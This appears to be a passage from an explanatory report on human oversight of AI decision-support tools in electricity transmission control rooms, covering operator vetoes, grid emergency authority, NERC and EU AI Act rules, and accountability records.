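An operator's veto can make results worse. In a hypothetical example, an AI gives the right proposal in 95 of 100 cases. The operator corrects one of the five errors but replaces four good proposals with bad ones, which leaves 92 correct decisions.

| | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 95 |
| Errors that the operator corrects | +1 |
| Good proposals that the operator spoils | −4 |
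| AI and operator together | 92 |

The veto improves the total only if the operator corrects more proposals than they spoil:

*share of errors corrected × number of errors > share of good proposals spoiled × number of good proposals*

With five errors and 95 good proposals, the operator must be 19 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a good proposal just to break even. This operator corrects 20% of errors and spoils about 4% of good proposals, which makes a correction less than five times as likely. If the AI were right only 70 times out of 100, the same operator would correct six errors and spoil about three good proposals, raising the number of correct decisions from 70 to 73. The same person's veto can therefore improve the results of a mediocre AI but worsen those of a better one.

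The ACAT experiment contains a possible example of a spoiled decision. In the scenario where a transformer was lost in the west, the engineer found a solution on his study screen that removed every violation. On the simulated live system, he used an untested version that left out one step, switching a reactor, because he was confident that fewer actions would be enough. Some violations remained. It is unclear how much of his original solution came from ACAT.

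Counting right and wrong decisions can also undervalue the operator. If the error they corrected would have caused a blackout and the four bad replacements each meant some unnecessary redispatch, the veto was well worth having. The count can also overvalue them, so a TSO has to weigh each case by its consequences.

The comparison also depends on what would happen without the pair. If the operator alone would be right in 85 cases, the pair's 92 is better than the operator's result but worse than the AI's 95. If the AI has no authority to act, the control room could not have obtained 95.

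Software can make the veto safer by checking the operator's replacement as well as the AI's proposal. If a contingency study caught three of the four bad replacements and the operator went back to the AI's original plans, the pair would be right in 95 cases. To do better than the AI alone, the operator would have to find more of its errors and still have the veto to reject them.

### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

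**Comparing options.** GridOptions gives operators a list of plans to compare, an approach known as Evaluative AI. Its usability study showed that operators can work with such a list, but not that they spot bad plans more often than they would with a single recommendation. Comparing plans also can't reveal an error that affects all of them, such as a wrong forecast.

**Deciding before seeing the advice.** An operator who first writes down a plan has to think about the problem and can then compare that plan with the AI's proposal. Zinsli and colleagues suggest a version in which the person states a hypothesis and the AI provides evidence for and against it. This keeps the person's knowledge in use, but Zinsli and colleagues give no test results.

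The ACAT engineer's second encounter with the southern transformer scenario offers a slight hint of what happens when operators decide before seeing the advice. He had already solved the scenario alone. When he saw ACAT's advice, he took almost twice as long, made more checks and changed the grid about half as much. One trial can't show whether his earlier decision, practice or ACAT caused these differences. Many emergencies would not allow the extra time, so deciding first suits day-ahead planning better than real-time operation. Operators may also become attached to their first idea and so reject good advice more often.

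**Showing uncertainty.** Warnings about doubtful advice can help operators decide what to check. Suppose five of 100 proposals are wrong and an operator has time to check only 20. A random 20 would include one wrong proposal on average. If the software labels 20 proposals as uncertain and four of the wrong ones are among them, the operator can check those 20 instead.

This works only if the labels are accurate and operators look at them. The National Academies warn that making a system more transparent helps only once it has a person's attention. Transparency also can't make up for poor advice. Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded from the ACAT survey that developers should improve the tool's performance as well as its explanations. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* describes earlier interviews with pilots, who similarly worried less about seeing how the AI worked than about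 whether it could handle complex situations or would become a burden.

**Practising without the AI** has the best experimental support of the four. The National Academies describe studies in which periods of manual work reduced workload, kept people more engaged, improved joint performance and helped them retain skills. These studies concerned other automated tasks, so they don't establish how often a TSO's operators should practise or for how long.

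Operators could practise without putting the grid at risk by solving recorded cases in a simulator. They could also make a day-ahead plan while GridOptions runs with its results hidden, then compare the two plans before anyone commits to one. PNNL's simulated control room already lets operators practise handling unusual events, and PNNL's AI training includes exercises in which people learn where a model fails by sorting its correct classifications from its incorrect ones. For GridOptions, trainers could use past days when the best plan it listed would still have left an overload.

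### Supportive AI

*The supportive AI framework* (2025), from AI4REALNET, says that people often can't cope with having to accept or reject an AI's answer. It goes beyond improving recommendations and proposes four kinds of support that help people think through the problem. The examples below adapt Hamouche and colleagues' general descriptions to a line that an operator expects to reach 105% at 16:00.

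| Kind of support | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Shows relevant information or explains it | Displays which wind farms add most to the line's loading |
| Exploration | Lets the operator try things out | Calculates the loading if the wind rises or a coupler opens |
| Animation | Prompts the operator to reflect | Asks which signs led the operator to expect 105% |
| Mirroring | Shows operators patterns in their own behaviour | Reports that their estimates on windy afternoons are usually too low |

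Hamouche and colleagues link these functions to a learning cycle of experience, reflection, forming general rules and testing them. Suppose the line reaches 112%. The AI replays the afternoon and shows where the outcome differed from the estimate. The operator concludes that a northerly wind loads the line more than expected and tests that rule on past days in a simulator. The next time the AI proposes a plan for a windy afternoon, the operator has a better basis for questioning it.

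Operators can explore an AI system by trying different inputs to find out where its advice changes or fails. Exploration seems the easiest approach to justify, because contingency studies already give operators a limited form of it. Mussi and colleagues also prefer it to simple explanations, which they think require users to trust the AI blindly.

Animation and mirroring need more care. A question that helps after a shift could be a nuisance during an overload. Some proposed mirroring functions show where operators looked and compare it with where experts looked. This could help a trainee, but operators might object if managers could use the same records to assess them. Comparing the operator with the AI can also teach the wrong lesson if the AI, not the operator, missed something.

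Hamouche and colleagues present the framework as a conceptual design. They assume that AI that solves problems and makes suggestions does not systematically teach people, and they had not yet shown that their alternative does. An evaluation would need to follow operators for months and test them without the AI, since good results with the AI could hide a loss of skill.

### RAND's simulations concern companies

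*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), models power generators and load aggregators, which supply power to consumers. It does not model control room staff or anyone who receives advice. An article for general readers based on the paper, from the American research organisation RAND, reports that the performance of a simulated grid began to slip as more "grid operators" used AI. A reader could easily mistake this for evidence about people in control rooms.

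In the model, each company repeatedly chooses how much power to produce or how much demand to serve. Companies with AI can consider every possible choice, while those without it consider only choices close to their current one. Better options are more likely, but a company sometimes picks a poor one:

*probability of an option ∝ exp(T × its benefit to the company)*

The parameter *T* sets how strongly companies favour the best option. If *T* times the benefit is 3, 2 and 0 for three options, a company picks them about 71%, 26% and 3.5% of the time. Even the worst available choice is a small change for a company without AI, but it may be a huge one for a company with AI, and the others may be unable to compensate.

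Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each level of adoption, from one generator and one aggregator with AI to 12 of each. With few adopters, the system moved towards its best overall result. With more, it approached that result faster, but a growing number of runs then fell into a much worse state. When the researchers restricted companies with AI to small changes as well, the system settled into a stable state, but a worse one than it reached with a few unrestricted adopters.

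According to RAND's article, companies without AI struggled to make sense of unexpected moves by companies that had it. In the working paper, they struggle because their options are limited, and the model doesn't include any failure to understand. Tapia and colleagues also gave AI other advantages, such as faster decisions and more reliable communications, but these didn't cause a similar collapse.

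The paper had not been formally peer reviewed, and its researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on. It gives a reason to test what happens when many companies' AI systems can make large changes at once. But it provides no evidence about how an operator treats a proposal from GridOptions, or whether giving more operators such a tool would make a control room perform worse.

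## Who has authority over critical decisions

An operator who can reject a plan from GridOptions has authority over the software, but the operator's authority over power producers depends on the state of the grid. Under normal conditions, an operator can only ask a plant to cut its output, but in an emergency the operator can order it to.

### Authority in the four states of the grid

The European Union's System Operation Guideline, a 2017 regulation, defines when a grid is in the normal, alert, emergency or blackout state. Koster describes what TenneT's operators may do in each state. The table gives the parts of the definitions that matter most for congestion and applies them to two parallel circuits, each with a limit of 100 MW.

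| State | Definition | Example | TenneT operators' authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Flows are within limits and would stay there after any listed failure, once the TSO had taken remedial action | The circuits carry 90 MW together | Monitor, and postpone maintenance that would cause congestion they could not resolve |
| Alert | Flows are within limits, but some failure would break a limit even after remedial action | The circuits carry 120 MW together, and nothing could relieve the remaining one in time | Ask producers to cut output, and use paid buy-outs if they refuse |
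| Emergency | A flow is outside its limits | One circuit trips and the other carries 120 MW | Instruct producers, who need not consent |
| Blackout | The TSO's area has lost over half its demand, or all voltage for at least three minutes | The failure spreads across the area | Instruct producers, as in an emergency |

The definitions take remedial actions into account, so the two circuits could together carry 120 MW in the normal state if a controller could relieve the remaining circuit fast enough after one tripped. Installing a controller can therefore change what operators may demand of producers, even before it acts. A TSO's limits can also allow temporary overloads. If a circuit may carry 120 MW for 20 minutes, the grid would not enter the emergency state as soon as the other circuit tripped.

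Operators need to know whether a loading figure is N-0 (the current loading) or N-1 (the loading expected if one component failed), because their authority depends on it. The 120% in the TenneT incident could have been either. A current loading above the permitted limit would be an emergency, in which the operator could give orders. If the figure was for N-1, the operator would have needed the producers' agreement. If an AI displayed "120%" without labelling it N-0 or N-1, the operator would not know whether they could give orders or needed that agreement.

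The guideline is less clear than TenneT's practice about when producers must obey a TSO's instructions. In the normal and alert states, a TSO must assess its remedial actions together with the affected grid users and choose actions that keep everybody secure. In worse states, it must coordinate only "to the extent possible". The users' duty to carry out instructions appears in the paragraph on those worse states, but the sentence doesn't mention a state. TenneT's practice fits the narrower reading, in which the duty begins with an emergency.

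A grid also enters the emergency state when important tools, including those for monitoring, switching and security analysis, are lost for more than 30 minutes, even if every line is within its limits. TenneT could lose GridOptions today and still run contingency studies, so that loss would probably not count as an emergency. If an AI became the operators' only practical way to analyse the grid's security, its failure might count.

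### The North American rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the United States and much of Canada. In these standards, a "Transmission Operator" is a company, roughly what Europeans call a TSO, and a "System Operator" is a person in the control room. Under NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6), a Transmission Operator must keep its area reliable by acting itself or by issuing Operating Instructions. *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions*, which NERC filed in 2015, describes the same two powers for reliability coordinators, which oversee wider areas.

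Producers must comply with an Operating Instruction unless it is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If they can't comply, they must tell the company. The rule applies equally in alerts and emergencies, so a producer can't make compliance conditional on payment, as it can during an alert at TenneT. NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel. Under that definition, a message from an AI would not oblige a producer to comply until a person had issued it.

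The standard also gives control room operators the authority to approve planned outages of their monitoring and control equipment. For example, an IT department couldn't take a monitoring system offline for an update during a storm without their approval.

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires a certificate for anyone in a real-time position that controls the main grid. In NERC's (2010) response to comments on a draft of these rules, the drafters wrote that the certified operator at a position has "ultimate responsibility" for its reliability tasks. They refused to add an exception for companies moving to a backup control centre in an emergency. By the same reasoning, a company could hardly leave an AI in charge of a certified operator's position while its certified operators were busy elsewhere.

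NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* requires a systematic training programme for operators. According to FERC, the US federal energy regulator, the task force investigating the August 2003 blackout urged NERC to require training in recognising and responding to abnormal activity in automation systems. Before the blackout, one company's alarm system had failed without its operators noticing. These standards regulate companies and people and contain no separate rules for AI, but operators would face much the same problem if an AI stopped warning them about overloads.

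### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU also regulates the software through its Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024. The Act sets extensive requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. It defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. One of the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function.

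Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

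The last requirement would be the hardest to meet for an AI that did the switching itself, because stopping halfway through a sequence could leave a line overloaded. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign their oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not yet bind any TSO. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendments took effect on July 27 and moved the duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists individually, including electricity supply, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

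### Does GridOptions fall under the Act?

It is unsettled whether GridOptions legally counts as AI. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a TSO's control room, but the Act has its own definition, which covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as recommendations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on that definition exclude some mathematical optimisation and classical heuristics. TenneT could argue that GridOptions is ordinary optimisation because its search relies on load-flow calculations and a standard route-finding method, but it could not argue this for an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

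If GridOptions is AI, the next question is whether it is a safety component. It helps to keep the grid secure, and a bad plan could contribute to an overload. But an operator chooses the plan, contingency studies can check it, and protection equipment still disconnects a line that overheats. The recital's word "directly" therefore favours not classing GridOptions as a safety component. An AI that cut wind farms' output by itself to prevent an overload would much more clearly be one.

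Giving advice does not by itself exempt GridOptions from the EU AI Act. Article 14's warning about automation bias refers specifically to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. The Act exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does preparatory work and doesn't materially influence the decision. GridOptions prepares a decision, but it also determines which 20 or 30 plans an operator sees, so its influence is hard to call immaterial.

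As adopted in 2024, the Act generally does not apply to high-risk systems that were in service before its duties began, unless their design later changes significantly. TenneT already uses GridOptions, but the proposed interface that lets operators constrain and repeat the search might be a significant change. Having the AI execute its own plans almost certainly would be one.

### Five conditions for real control

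A TSO can test whether an operator is really in control by checking five conditions. The checks below are proposals, not an established test.

| Condition | How a TSO could check it |
|---|---|
| Enough time | Measure how long operators need to check a plan and replace it if necessary |
| An understandable basis for judgement | Ask operators to explain from the screen why the plan works and which forecast it uses |
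| At least one workable alternative | Confirm that another measure would relieve the overload and is still available |
| Technical power to refuse or reverse | Reject or stop the AI at each step in a simulator and see whether the grid stays secure |
| Skill to act without the AI | Give operators past cases with the tool switched off |

Article 14 covers an operator's ability to understand an AI system and to override or stop it. It sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't require an alternative to the AI's proposal, so an operator could have every ability it lists and still have no choice but to accept the proposal.

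#### A real-time decision

Suppose a transformer trips and the operator has 15 minutes to end an overload. An AI searches for three minutes and proposes opening a coupler at the North substation. Checking for crews and then opening the coupler will take five minutes.

*time to decide = time to the deadline − search time − time to carry out the plan*

This leaves seven minutes. If the operator needs four minutes to check the plan and two to check another, there is just enough time to reject the first and check the second. If the AI had searched for five minutes, only five would remain, and the operator could find that the plan was bad but could not finish checking a replacement. This margin is more important because people under severe time pressure relied more on AI suggestions in research by Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), which Koster cites.

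The second plan must also be usable if the first one fails. If both plans use the same coupler and it jams, the operator can use neither. A plant that needs three hours to start is too slow to help, but in the emergency state the operator has the authority to order a running plant to reduce its output. This may provide the missing alternative if the plant can respond within minutes.

The operator can usually close the coupler again if the flows turn out badly. An order that shuts a plant down completely may take hours to undo, so the operator needs stronger grounds to give it. To check the remaining condition, trainers could repeat the case in a simulator without the AI and see whether operators still end the overload in 15 minutes.

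#### A day-ahead decision

Suppose the forecast shows an N-1 loading of 108% at 16:00 tomorrow, and GridOptions lists three plans that would keep it below 100%. The operator has all evening to compare them and can reject all three without having to undo anything, because nobody has switched anything yet. Redispatch is also available if the operator calls the slow producer by 13:00 tomorrow. An operator who first doubts the plans at 12:55 has only five minutes to make that call, even though the overload is about three hours away.

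The operators' basis for judging the plans is a greater weakness here, because all three plans rely on the same forecast. A TSO could add an undeclared plant to a past case and count how many operators noticed it. Repeating the exercise without GridOptions would show whether they could also devise their own plan.

An operator who approves a plan the evening before should not be committed to carrying it out. Under the System Operation Guideline, TSOs must activate remedial actions as close to real time as possible, taking into account how urgent the actions are and how long they take. If the forecast changes after approval, the software should therefore ask the operator to confirm the plan again while at least one alternative is still available.

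### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can take the blame for failures of automated systems that they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

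One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had misread the situation partly because of that display. A grid controller could mislead operators in the same way if its screen showed that it had ordered a wind farm to reduce its output but not whether the wind farm had done so.

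An advisory tool can also put an operator in this position. Suppose that, 30 seconds before the deadline, the tool recommends a plan based on a wrong forecast. The operator approves it, and the overload gets worse. If the log contains only the operator's name and the time of the click, the approval will look like a free human decision.

Koster recommends defining roles clearly and keeping responsibility anchored in human expertise. Clear roles would help, but keeping responsibility with the operator while an AI takes over more of the work could make the problem worse. The System Operation Guideline makes the TSO responsible for managing security violations, and TOP-001-6 also assigns its duties to companies. Neither rule prevents a company from blaming an employee afterwards.

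#### Records

Under TOP-001-6, a company can use dated logs and voice recordings to prove that it acted. These capture what people did and said but may miss what the software showed them. For each piece of AI advice, a useful record would include the software and forecast versions, the plans and warnings on the screen, the operator's checks, and the reason for the decision. It would also include when the advice appeared and when the operator had to act, so that an investigator could calculate how much time the operator had.

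The EU guideline requires regional security coordinators, which recommend remedial actions to several TSOs, to report each year how often TSOs refuse them and why. A TSO could likewise record how often its operators refuse AI advice and their reasons. If operators repeatedly refused advice because of maintenance crews, that would show that the tool lacked the maintenance schedule. A year without refusals could mean that the advice was excellent or that nobody was checking it, so the TSO would need to test operators with some bad advice in a simulator.

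#### Limits and fallback procedures

A TSO can restrict what an AI may do without human approval. For example, it could allow an AI to cut up to 20 MW of wind power in one area but not to disconnect customers or give up N-1 security. Managers and engineers should sign off on these limits. If the AI caused harm while staying within them, the people who set the limits would be responsible, rather than the operator on shift.

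The EU guideline already requires every TSO to have a plan for losing critical tools and to review it at least once a year. For an AI, the plan could specify who takes over, which configuration the grid should return to and which studies operators can still run. The European Union's *Network code on electricity emergency and restoration* (2017) also covers simulations and tests of how TSOs restore the grid, and TSOs could run some of these without the AI.

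An untested fallback procedure gives operators little protection. TOP-001-6 requires companies to test the backup for their control centre's data exchange at least every 90 days, and to start restoring it within two hours if the test fails. A TSO could switch off its AI on a similar schedule, at a quiet time, to find out whether operators can manage without it.

### Should a person have to confirm every action?

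Supporters of mandatory confirmation can argue that operators know things the software doesn't, such as that a crew has arrived at a substation. Confirmation also makes operators look at what the AI is doing. CIGRE, an international association of power system engineers, warns that with less human oversight, people may understand less about how AI-driven decisions affect operations. This warning is an expert judgement, but it is consistent with research on people losing track of automated processes.

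Opponents of requiring operators to confirm actions can point to events that are over before anybody could read a message. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) reports a NERC alert about large computing loads, such as data centres. NERC had observed these loads suddenly reducing their demand, and causing power oscillations, within seconds, which left "little or no room for real-time responses". A countermeasure that had to wait for an operator's click would come too late. Operators who have to confirm hundreds of routine actions may also start clicking without looking, and confirmation would then delay the actions without checking them.

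For slower decisions, the operator's checking time matters more than the AI's speed. If advice arrives in three seconds but takes four minutes to check, the decision still takes about four minutes. In its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, expects machine-learning advice to help operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. But the engineer who tested ACAT was often slower with its advice.

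Whether operator confirmation improves safety also depends on how much more harm a wrong action does than a late one. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 actions and 10 are wrong. Operators catch four of the wrong ones but confirm 20 good ones too late. If wrong and late actions do equal harm, confirmation prevents four failures and causes 20. If a wrong action does ten times as much harm as a late one, confirmation prevents twice as much harm as it causes. These figures are invented, and a transmission system operator (TSO) would have to measure its own in a simulator before relying on such a comparison.

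*A Conceptual Framework* would also have a regulatory officer check whether the final decision complies with the required standards. A second approval would take time the operator needs during an overload, so it would be better suited to planning or a later review. The AI Act doesn't generally require anyone to confirm each action of a high-risk system.

A TSO can therefore choose what the AI does if the operator doesn't respond. The AI could wait for confirmation before opening a coupler where a crew might be working, but cut 5 MW from a wind farm after 60 seconds unless somebody stopped it. For events that last seconds, people would have to authorise the response in advance. The 60-second countdown is the riskiest of the three for accountability, because an operator dealing with another overload may never see it. If the cut then causes trouble, the log should not record the operator's silence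 as consent.
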